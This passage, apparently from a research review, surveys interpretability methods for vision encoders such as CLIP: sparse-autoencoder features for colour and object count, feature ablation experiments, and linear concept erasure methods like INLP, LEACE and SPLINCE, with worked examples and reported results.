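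An attention head may be too large a unit for removing just one concept. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) divides the last layer of a convolutional version of CLIP into smaller units, each pairing one neuron with one attention head. Some of these pairs appeared to respond to a single concept, but others still mixed several. Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for finer units, because they learn features from the network's vectors instead of using its existing components.

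## Can sparse autoencoders isolate colour and count features?

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find units inside CLIP that appear to respond to yellow, to blue or to blond hair. Suppressing such units has changed which bird species a classifier predicts and slightly improved how well CLIP classifies people's gender in photographs. The evidence covers a few colours in narrow tasks. None of the studies below describes a unit that responds to the number of objects, but the researchers were not looking for one.

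### How a sparse autoencoder works

Unlike attention heads, which are part of the encoder, a sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that researchers train on the encoder's vectors while the encoder stays frozen. They train one because of the superposition hypothesis. As *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time. If so, a vector of 768 numbers could carry thousands of concepts, and no single number in it would stand for one of them.

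Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a common version of the method. If x is the encoder's vector for one patch, the autoencoder first computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result has one number for each feature, called the feature's activation. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector as

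x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where d_k is the direction of feature k. The directions together form the dictionary. The dictionary of Stevens and colleagues has 24,576 directions for vectors of 768 numbers.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. The Top-K autoencoder instead keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. Neither version uses labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

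### Removing one feature

The reconstruction x̂ never matches x exactly. If researchers passed an edited reconstruction to the next layer, the encoder would lose the error e = x − x̂ as well as the feature they meant to remove. Stevens and colleagues therefore add the error back. Removing feature k completely then gives

x′ = e + (x̂ − f_k d_k) = x − f_k d_k.

Suppose that a patch on a banana has the vector x = (3.1, 4). The dictionary has a "yellow" direction (1, 0) and an "elongated" direction (0, 1), with activations 3 and 4. Leaving out the constant b_dec, the reconstruction is (3, 4) and the error is (0.1, 0). Removing "yellow" gives

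x′ = (3.1, 4) − 3 · (1, 0) = (0.1, 4).

A classifier might score "banana" as 0.5·x₁ + x₂ and "cucumber" as 1.3·x₂. The edit lowers the "banana" score from 5.55 to 4.05 and leaves "cucumber" at 5.2, so the classifier's answer changes from "banana" to "cucumber". This shows that the classifier relied on yellow to name the banana.

The remaining 0.1 could be noise or some yellow that the autoencoder failed to capture. Keeping the error therefore limits unintended changes but may leave part of the concept in place.

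### Colour features in published dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes PatchSAE, an autoencoder with 49,152 features trained on the eleventh of the twelve layers of a CLIP encoder. The researchers labelled a feature by looking at the images where its average activation was highest and the patches where it was active. When they compared two pictures of hens, a "hen" feature was active in both and a "yellow" feature in only one. They also show a "blue" feature that responds to both the colour and the written word, as do some of the neurons that Arias and colleagues found in CLIP.

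Two statistics help to show whether a feature is tied to one kind of object. The first is label entropy. If p_c is the share of a feature's activation that comes from images of class c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c.

The entropy is 0 when all of the feature's top images belong to one class, and log 10 ≈ 2.3 when the activation is spread evenly over ten. A "dog" feature can also have high entropy, because ImageNet has many dog breeds. The second statistic therefore measures how far apart the classes are in ImageNet's ordering, which groups related classes. Lim and colleagues expect a "blue" feature to score high on both, since blue things belong to unrelated classes. Many high-entropy features had no clear meaning, so high entropy alone is weak evidence that a feature represents a concept.

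Stevens and colleagues chose part of an image, such as a blue jay's wing, found the features most active there, and looked at the patches from other images that activated those features most. In CLIP, they found features they labelled "blue feathers", "yellow feathers" and "red feathers". These labels tie each colour to birds, and they did not test whether the features respond to blue cars or yellow fruit. In DINOv2, they edited features for things such as sand, beds and cars. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders on DINOv2 and SigLIP to study how stable the features are rather than to find colours.

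Top images alone are not enough to determine what a colour feature responds to. A feature whose top images all show ripe bananas could be any of the four kinds in this table. Testing it on recoloured photographs would show which kind it is.

| The feature responds to | Yellow banana | Grey banana | Grey lemon | Yellow car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible yellow | active | inactive | inactive | active |
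| Canonical yellow | active | active | active | inactive |
| Bananas of any colour | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| Yellow bananas only | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |

Neither Lim and colleagues nor Stevens and colleagues report a test like this for their colour features.

A small set of test images can also mislead. Stevens and colleagues found a DINOv2 feature that was active on their pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. A "yellow" feature might likewise be weakly active on images that look nothing like the ones that activate it most. Removing the feature would subtract those weaker activations too, so any resulting change in classification might have little to do with yellow.

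The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the layer it is trained on. Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders on four layers and compared the features active on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The top features responded to the bridge itself in layer 11 and to its triangular shape in layers 5 and 8, while those in layer 2 were harder to interpret. Features for plain surface colour may therefore be easier to find before the last layers, where features more often stand for whole objects.

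### Where a count feature might be

None of these papers describes a feature for pairs, groups or written numerals. This is weak evidence that no such feature exists, because each paper shows only a small selection from thousands of features.

An encoder may also represent the number of objects without having a feature for that number. Lim and colleagues measure a feature's activity across an image by counting the patches where its activation exceeds a threshold. If each dog in a photograph covers 10 patches, a "dog" feature could be active in 10 patches for one dog and 30 for three. One could then infer the number of dogs from the patch count, although no feature stood for "three". Removing the "dog" feature would remove both the dogs and their number, much as masking the Go stones did in the experiment by Pang and colleagues.

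To remove number separately, researchers would need a feature that responds to three dogs, three cups and three strawberries but not to one large dog that fills the same area. The class token's vector may be a better place to look than the patch vectors, since it gathers information from the whole image. Researchers would also have to test the feature on written numerals. PatchSAE has a feature that detects the printed word "milk", so a feature for "three" might respond to the digit 3 on a house.

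Sparse autoencoders also have difficulty with rare features. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial vectors whose true features they knew. They made each vector by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, using some directions far more often than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

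Yellow things are common in photographs, while scenes with exactly seven objects of one kind are probably rare. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet could therefore fail to learn a feature for seven objects even if CLIP had one.

### Removing PatchSAE features

Lim and colleagues measured how much zero-shot classification depends on PatchSAE's features. They replaced the vectors in layer 11 with PatchSAE's reconstructions, switched features on or off, and measured accuracy on ImageNet.

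The intact model classified 68.25% of the images correctly. With every feature switched on, accuracy was 64.82%, and with every feature off it was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The 3.43-point drop from the intact model must come from the reconstruction error, because adding that error back would have restored the original vectors exactly. If researchers removed a colour feature in this set-up, they should compare the resulting accuracy with 64.82%, because comparing it with 68.25% would count the reconstruction error as part of the feature's effect.

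The researchers then switched off the features that were active most often in each class, and accuracy fell substantially. Switching off the same number of random features had little effect until the number became large, and the same was true of features that were common across the whole dataset.

This shows that some features matter much more than others for a given class, but it doesn't separate colour from the rest. The most active features for lemons might include "yellow", "citrus fruit" and "lemon", and the experiment removes them together. A general colour feature, active in many classes, might behave more like the features common to the whole dataset, whose removal did little harm on average. To isolate the effect of colour, researchers would need to remove "yellow" alone and test classes with a characteristic colour, such as lemons.

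Another experiment by Lim and colleagues shows why finding a colour feature in a model is little evidence that the model uses it. They compared CLIP with MaPLe, a version adapted to a task by adding learned vectors to its input. On half of the classes in a set of 102 kinds of flower, accuracy was 56.32% with CLIP and 88.07% with MaPLe. Yet the features most active for each class were almost the same in both models. They concluded that adaptation had mainly changed which classes the features support. CLIP could similarly have a feature for yellow petals that contributes little to its zero-shot predictions.

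### Suppressing the colour of feathers

Stevens and colleagues did suppress individual colour features. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors to recognise 200 species of bird, which it did with 79.9% accuracy. They then edited the vectors for single photographs:

- Suppressing "blue feathers" changed the prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker.
- Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, a similar species with a grey chest.
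- Suppressing "red feathers" changed purple finch to field sparrow, which has similar bars on its wings but no red.

In each case the classifier switched to a bird that resembles the first except in colour. This suggests that the edits preserved much of the information about shape and markings, and that colour affected the classifier's choice between similar species.

These are individual examples, and the paper doesn't report how often suppressing a colour feature changes the predicted species, or how often suppressing a random feature does. Stevens and colleagues found the features with an interactive tool, which makes it easy to pick out striking cases. They also describe a tool that lets users change activations in both positive and negative directions, but they don't give the values used for the birds. A negative activation would add the opposite of "blue" to the vector, which is a stronger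 edit than removing blue.

For a proper test, researchers could use the same method to set the "blue feathers" feature to zero in every test photograph. They could then compare the change in accuracy for blue species with the change for other species, and with the change after zeroing equally active random features instead.

### Suppressing blondeness

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, come closer to such a test. They used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities with labels for gender and hair colour. CLIP had to classify each person as male or female. The researchers treated blond hair as a misleading cue and tried to remove it as follows:

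1. Measure the average activation of each feature on photographs of people with blond hair and on photographs of people without it.
2. Select the features whose average is higher for blond hair by more than a threshold.
3. Set the selected features to zero and measure how well CLIP classifies gender.
4. Repeat with other thresholds, choose the best one on a validation set, and test it on new photographs.

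They chose the threshold under two rules. Under the strict rule, they looked for the best accuracy both overall and in the worst group, meaning the combination of gender and hair colour that CLIP classified least accurately. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritised accuracy in the worst group and allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy across all layers and autoencoders tested.

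| What the researchers set to zero | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.78% | 77.78% |
| Features more active for blond hair | 81.11% | 86.67% |
| Random features | 77.78% | 78.89% |
| CLIP's own neurons, selected the same way | 78.89% | 80.56% |

The controls make the result more convincing. Random features barely improved on the original model, even though they had as many chances to score high by luck across the same layers and autoencoders. CLIP's own neurons did worse than the autoencoder features, which fits the researchers' observation that these neurons respond to several unrelated things.

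However, the gains are small in absolute terms. The scores for the worst group move in steps of about 0.56 points, which would fit a group of 180 photographs. If so, the strict rule corrected the predictions for six photographs and the relaxed rule for 16.

The researchers may also have removed more than hair colour. If most blond people in the photographs are women, features for long hair or make-up will also be more active on average for blond people. The top images for the selected features did show blond hair, but the researchers chose the threshold by its effect on gender classification and don't report whether CLIP could still recognise blond hair afterwards.

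Of the experiments found, this one comes closest to removing a colour from an encoder with a sparse autoencoder and measuring the effect on a classifier. It supports the claim that CLIP used something closely associated with blond hair as evidence of gender. It can't show how much CLIP's recognition of lemons depends on yellow, since colour is a useful cue there and removing it should lower accuracy.

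Joseph and colleagues also tried the opposite edit, setting single features to very high values in every patch. They tested 12,000 features from the last layer, and 1,322 of them strongly shifted CLIP's predictions towards particular words. This test could help check a feature's label, since a true "yellow" feature should make words for yellow more likely. But it doesn't measure how much CLIP relies on a feature, because a feature can have a large effect at an extreme value and almost none at the values that occur in ordinary images.

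### One concept in many features

The sparsity penalty can cause an autoencoder to represent a colour as part of the features for particular objects instead of as a separate feature. In the banana example, the autoencoder used "yellow" and "elongated" with activations 3 and 4 to produce the vector (3, 4). If the dictionary also has a "banana" direction, (0.6, 0.8), that direction alone produces the same vector with an activation of 5. The penalty is then proportional to 5 instead of 7, so training favours the "banana" feature.

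The "yellow" feature would then be inactive on bananas, though it might still be active on school buses and lemons. Removing it would leave the banana's vector unchanged, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use yellow to recognise bananas. Removing the "banana" feature instead would delete colour and shape together. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem, called feature absorption, in language models. Li cites a study by Mencattini and others in which autoencoders split one visual concept across several features.

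Removing many features at once is a partial solution. To stop CLIP from being misled by words written on pictures, Joseph and colleagues selected features that were more active when text was present, then added others with similar directions, for a total of 495, or about 1% of the dictionary. Removing them raised accuracy on three collections of such pictures, from 66% to 72% on one of them. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 points.

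A researcher could build a similar set of features for yellow, but a larger set is more likely to also contain information about lemons and buses. Ablating a group of attention heads has the same problem.

### Do the features survive retraining?

Two autoencoders trained on the same vectors learn partly different dictionaries if they start from different random values, but both should contain a "yellow" feature if "yellow" is a real component of the encoder. Li tested how much these differences affect removal by training five autoencoders in each of three settings and pairing each sampled feature with the feature in another autoencoder whose direction matched it best.

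Li removed each feature of a pair separately and recorded how the encoder's output changed. If δ is the change caused by the first removal and δ′ the change caused by the second, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over 500 images. A removal carries over if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

| Encoder and layer | Features in each autoencoder | Pairs whose removal carries over | Features that carry over to all four other autoencoders |
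|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

A similar direction was not enough, because two features can point the same way but be active on different patches. Splitting explains only a small part of the failures. When Li replaced the single matching feature with a weighted combination of all features in the second autoencoder, successes in the first setting rose only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560.

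The result does not show whether colour features are more or less stable than others. Li's autoencoders were also trained on only 4,000 images, far fewer than PatchSAE's ImageNet training set, and more varied data might produce more stable features. But the lowest figure comes from the middle of the encoder, where plain colour features may be easier to find than in the last layers. A single "yellow" feature from one training run is therefore weak evidence for a claim about the encoder.

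Li found that comparing what two features add to the vectors at the edited layer usually predicts whether removing one has the same effect as removing the other. This comparison takes fairly little compute and was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Researchers could train several autoencoders and keep only the colour features that pass this check.

### Comparison with random features

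Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. They trained autoencoders on language models in the usual way, and compared them with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version nearly matched normal training on several standard tests:

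- For interpretability, a language model described each feature, and a second one used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 90% for normal training.
- For detecting a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from a single feature, accuracy was 69% compared with 72%.
- For changing one fact in a model's answer without changing others, the score was 0.73 compared with 0.72.

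A feature whose direction stayed close to a random one can therefore still have a convincing label, and even allow a precise edit. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept such as "yellow" by chance.

The comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it may seem, because training can still change a direction a good deal while keeping its cosine with the starting point at 0.8. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders in general.

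Li's experiment gives some evidence that learned directions matter in vision encoders. When the second autoencoder had completely random directions, none of the 3,200 removals in any setting carried over. This shows that random features don't reproduce the effect of learned ones, but it doesn't show that the learned ones correspond to concepts such as colour.

The blondeness experiment lacks a control of this kind. As a control, Joseph and colleagues removed random features from a trained autoencoder, most of which presumably had nothing to do with hair. A stricter control would train an autoencoder with frozen random directions, select its "blond" features by the same four steps, and remove those. If worst-group accuracy rose just as much, the improvement would come from the selection procedure and not from any colour feature the autoencoder had found in CLIP.

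## Can colour or count be erased from the whole representation?

If researchers switch off one attention head or one sparse autoencoder feature, other heads and features may still encode the concept. Linear erasure edits the whole vector so that no linear classifier can recover the concept from any part of it. A formula achieves this exactly for one layer and one set of labelled images. However, nonlinear classifiers can often still recover the concept, and later layers can make it linearly recoverable again. A limited search found no study that erased colour or object count from an image encoder and then measured how well the encoder classified objects. The closest experiments erased backgrounds, facial attributes and signs of medical treatment.

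### Sensitivity is not removal

To find a direction for "red", researchers can train a linear probe to separate the vectors of red images from those of other images. The probe's weights form a direction v that points towards the red images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used such directions in TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which they introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). For each image of a class, TCAV calculates how fast the class score s changes as the image's vector x moves along v:

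S(x) = v · ∇s(x).

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. In one of the paper's examples, a network's score for "fire engine" was sensitive to the direction for red.

S measures the effect of adding a tiny amount of red, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing all of it. Suppose a vector contains an amount r of red, and the "fire engine" score equals r up to 1 and then stays at 1. For an image with r = 3, adding a little red changes nothing, so S is zero, but removing all the red would lower the score from 1 to 0. Now suppose the score is 0.01·r instead. S is positive for every image, so the TCAV score is 100%, but removing all the red from the same image lowers the class score by only 0.03. Pushing a vector along a count direction, as El-Shangiti and colleagues did to improve counting, doesn't remove the count either.

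### Null-space projection

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and others introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), does remove directions:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Delete each vector's component along the classifier's weights w, which gives x′ = x − w(w · x)/‖w‖².
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat until it can no longer predict the concept.

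An example with two numbers shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose x₁ increases with both an image's brightness and the number of objects in it, while x₂ increases only with brightness. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The object count z has covariance 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. The best linear probe for the count is proportional to 2x₁ − x₂, because subtracting x₂ cancels the brightness in x₁.

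Deleting the component along (2, −1) leaves a multiple of x₁ + 2x₂, which still contains some information about the count because it includes x₁. A second round removes the rest of the vector, including its information about brightness.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale in real networks. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) erased parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from the language model BERT. After twenty rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method removed 17 dimensions.

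### LEACE and its guarantee

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is based on the fact that a linear classifier can use the vectors to predict a category, such as a colour name, if and only if the average vector differs between categories. If the averages are all the same, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the vectors, for any of the usual loss functions.

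Belrose and colleagues prove one direction of this by showing that, with a convex loss, replacing every vector with the average vector of its category never raises a linear classifier's average loss. If all these averages are equal, the classifier receives the same input for every image after the replacement and can only guess.

Many edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance. It first rescales the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then deletes the directions that covary with the concept and undoes the rescaling. For a concept z that is a single number, such as object count, these steps reduce to

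r(x) = x − σσᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of x, and σ is the covariance of x with z.

The formula uses two different directions. Σ⁻¹σ is the direction in which a probe reads the count, and σ is the direction along which LEACE subtracts it. In the example, μ = 0, Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and σ = (1, 0). Then

σᵀΣ⁻¹x = (4/3)x₁ − (2/3)x₂ and σᵀΣ⁻¹σ = 4/3.

Their ratio is x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is the part of x₁ that brightness cannot predict. Subtracting this from x₁ gives

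r(x) = (0.5x₂, x₂).

LEACE therefore removes the count from x₁ but keeps the brightness. The table compares it with cruder edits.

| Edit | Result | Covariance with count | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| INLP, one round | (x₁ + 2x₂)/5 · (1, 2) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Setting x₁ to zero | (0, x₂) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| LEACE | (0.5x₂, x₂) | (0, 0) | 0.75 |

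The choice of erasure method can change an experiment's conclusion. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model then predicted words. INLP harmed prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE did little harm until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. INLP deleted hundreds of dimensions, so much of its effect may have been unrelated to parts of speech.

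### One number or ten categories

Researchers must decide how to code a concept before erasing it. If they code object count as one number, LEACE removes one direction, and the guarantee covers only linear predictions of that number, judged by squared error. It does not cover a classifier that detects one particular count. Suppose one component of the vector is 1 for images with two objects and 0 for images with one or three, and the three counts are equally common. This component has zero covariance with the count, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, and a classifier can still use it to identify images with two objects.

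Coding the count as separate categories would remove this component too, because the average vector for pairs would have to match those for the other counts. It also removes more directions. Each image belongs to exactly one category, so the covariances with k categories add up to zero, and at most k − 1 of them are independent. This is why erasing 18 parts of speech removed 17 dimensions. Erasing ten count categories, or the ten colour names that Chen and colleagues used, would remove up to nine. A researcher could instead describe an object's colour by its average red, green and blue values, which would remove up to three dimensions, but a linear classifier might then still recover colour names that do not vary linearly with those values.

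Nine directions are few in a vector of 768 numbers, but their importance depends on what else they encode. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) removed directions from the final vectors of several models and measured accuracy on ImageNet. Removing the directions it identifies as noise had no effect, while removing the same number of random directions generally lowered accuracy, and did so strongly for CLIP's ViT-L/14. A test that erases colour therefore needs a control that removes the same number of random directions.

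Erasure also needs many labelled images, because LEACE guarantees it only on the images used to fit the eraser. CountBench has 540 images, fewer than the 768 numbers in a typical vector. With so few images, a linear probe could fit almost any labels by coincidence, and an eraser would partly remove these coincidences instead of the count. Some of the count would probably remain readable on new images.

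### Protecting the class label

LEACE keeps the edit small, but it doesn't distinguish between information that matters for naming objects and information that does not. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE (called SPLICE in one version of the paper), looks for the smallest linear edit P that satisfies

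PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy,

where Σ_xz is the covariance of the vectors with the concept and Σ_xy is their covariance with the task label y. The first condition erases the concept, and the second preserves the linear relationship with the label.

Suppose the class label in the example has covariance (1, 1) with the two numbers. LEACE reduces this to (0.5, 1). SPLINCE keeps it at (1, 1) by producing (x₂, x₂), but the mean squared change rises from 0.75 to 1.

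The choice of edit makes no difference if researchers retrain the classifier. The vectors (0, x₂), (0.5x₂, x₂) and (x₂, x₂) all contain the same information. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after any two edits of this kind that delete the same directions. The choice matters when the classifier stays fixed, as in zero-shot classification with CLIP. A fixed score of x₁ + x₂ would become x₂, 1.5x₂ or 2x₂, depending on the edit.

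SPLINCE can also strengthen the information it is meant to protect. Researchers erased gender stereotypes about occupations from the last layer of Llama 2 7B, while trying to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". The odds ratio for the effect of factual gender on the model's choice between "he" and "she" was 15.71 in the original model, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE. When SPLINCE was used to erase smiling from photographs of faces while preserving glasses, it tended to darken the area around the eyes of people who wore glasses. A classifier might therefore do well after such an edit partly because the edit made the class easier to recognise.

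SPLINCE cannot erase canonical colour while preserving all linear information about the object's class. If every lemon counts as yellow, the covariance with "yellow" is the sum of the covariances with "lemon", "daffodil" and all the other yellow classes, so an edit that preserves each of these also preserves the covariance with "yellow". Erasing visible colour may also be impossible, because the covariances with 1,000 class labels can span all 768 dimensions, and preserving them all would then rule out any change. The method is better suited to a few classes, such as lemons and limes in varied colours.

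### What nonlinear classifiers recover

An erased concept can survive in combinations of components. Suppose that an encoder represents four objects as follows:

| Object | Canonical colour | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | yellow | (1, 1) |
| Daffodil | yellow | (−1, −1) |
| Strawberry | red | (1, −1) |
| Fire engine | red | (−1, 1) |

If all four objects are equally common, the average vector is (0, 0) for both colours, so no linear probe can predict the colour and LEACE has nothing to remove. A nonlinear classifier can still predict the colour by checking whether the two numbers have the same sign. A linear classifier can also name all four objects by comparing a vector with each row of the table, and the colour follows from the name. Linear erasure of canonical colour therefore need not reduce object recognition at all.

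He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, used LEACE to erase attributes from the CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE vectors of CelebA photographs, then measured how much nonlinear classifiers could still recover. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept to erase. The table gives the range of averages across the four encoders. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the attribute higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance.

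| Classifier trained to recover the erased attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the images used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new images | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new images | 0.863–0.903 |

The guarantee held exactly on the images used for fitting and approximately on new ones, but the small neural networks still recovered most attributes well. CelebA's labels include hair colour, but these averages cover many attributes and don't give a separate result for colour.

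Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the vector, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. This limitation matters less at the final linear step of zero-shot classification than in the middle of an encoder, where many nonlinear layers follow.

### When the next layer restores the concept

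Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, found that an erased quantity returned almost at once. They studied AION-1, a transformer that takes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. A small network trained on its output predicts redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance. The researchers applied LEACE to the output of the first of AION-1's 12 blocks to erase a measure of how far the galaxy's light spreads out.

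They used R² to measure how well linear probes predicted this quantity. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Erasure lowered R² from 0.903 to 0, but after the attention step of the second block it had returned to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the intact model.

The probes used the average of all the vectors for a galaxy, but the spread of its light also depends on how the patches are arranged. The next attention step could probably recalculate the spread from what remained in the individual patches. Object count could return in the same way, since an encoder that still has vectors for five separate strawberries can recalculate their number.

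The erasure still had some lasting effect. A redshift probe at the end of the encoder lost 0.054 in R², compared with 0.011 after a control erasure with shuffled labels. The restored information evidently did not fully replace the original.

A concept can also escape an edit by spreading to other patches. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran classifiers on an image with a visual cue, such as a background, and on a copy without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the vectors at the cue's location with those from the copy. They then calculated how much of the cue's effect on the class score this removed:

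(score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue).

If the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it, a replacement that lowers the score from 8 to 5.3 removes 90% of the effect. Replacing the vectors removed most of the effect in early layers but often removed little in later ones, because information about the cue had spread elsewhere. Removing yellow only from the patches of a lemon may likewise miss information that has already spread, so the edit should cover every patch and the class token.

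Belrose and colleagues propose *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer. Each erasure changes what the later layers receive, so they fit the erasers in sequence. They erase the concept from the input to the first layer, run that layer on the edited vectors, fit the next eraser on the result, and repeat this through the last layer.

The researchers scrubbed information about parts of speech from several language models and measured how well the models then predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Scrubbing raised LLaMA 7B's score from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method called SAL, which does not adjust for correlations between components, raised it to 3.24. If the researchers had used only SAL, they would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

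Scrubbing has two weaknesses for count. First, it erased the concept only at the input to each block. In AION-1, the quantity was readable again after a block's attention step, in time for the same block's MLP to use it. Preventing this would take another eraser between attention and the MLP.

The other problem is that erasing count from patch vectors can also erase object identity. If all strawberry patches share a vector u, the average patch vector moves along u as the count increases. An eraser fitted on patches labelled with the image's count would therefore remove u, which is the information that a patch shows a strawberry. Erasing count from the class token or the final image vector avoids this problem.

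### Erased overall, readable within each class

Even a linear classifier may recover an erased colour once it knows the object's class. Suppose that half of a set of images show lemons and half show limes. Of the lemons, 90% are yellow and 10% green, and the limes have the opposite proportions. The encoder's vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for lemons and 0 for limes, and the second is 1 for yellow and 0 for green. Applying LEACE to colour sets the second number to 0.5 for every image and changes the first as follows:

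| Fruit | Share of its class | First number before | First number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow lemon | 90% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Green lemon | 10% | 1 | 1.4 |
| Yellow lime | 10% | 0 | −0.4 |
| Green lime | 90% | 0 | 0.4 |

The average is now 0.5 for both yellow and green fruit, as LEACE requires. But the first number, which originally depended only on class, now also depends on colour within each class, since yellow lemons score 0.8 less than green ones. The gap between ordinary lemons and ordinary limes has shrunk from 1 to 0.2. With a little noise, a classifier would often confuse them, but it could easily separate green lemons from yellow limes.

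He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If the class and the concept are associated, no linear edit can erase the concept both overall and within each class while preserving a linear difference between the classes. The result also applies to SPLINCE, because it erases the concept overall.

They found the effect in chest X-rays, using an encoder called RAD-DINO. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat one. Erasing the tube with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. The drop was largest for the usual pairing of a collapsed lung with a tube, where the AUROC for separating these patients from patients with neither fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. The AUROC of a small neural network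 trained on the same task fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

After erasure, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The best classifiers, which also received the diagnosis, reached an AUROC of 0.771 within the two groups, down from 0.870 before erasure. Much of this performance depended on nonlinear classifiers, as linear ones reached only 0.606.

The researchers therefore propose TC-LEACE, which erases the concept within each class but keeps the difference between classes. In the fruit example, it would leave the first number unchanged and set the second to 0.9 for every lemon and 0.1 for every lime, the average amounts of yellow in each class. This removes the colour difference between a yellow lemon and a green one but keeps the typical colour of each fruit. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE kept the linear classifier's AUROC at 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable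 within each diagnosis as LEACE did.

### The nearest tests on object classification

Waterbirds, the dataset that combines birds with matching or misleading backgrounds, is the closest substitute for a colour or count test. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) took the final vectors of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, reduced each to 128 numbers, and then erased the background information with several methods. The table gives accuracy for the worst-classified combination of bird and background.

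| Edit | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.54% |
| INLP | 27.88% |
| LEACE | 13.71% |
| SPLINCE | 13.71% |
| Disentangling, then LEACE | 74.45% |

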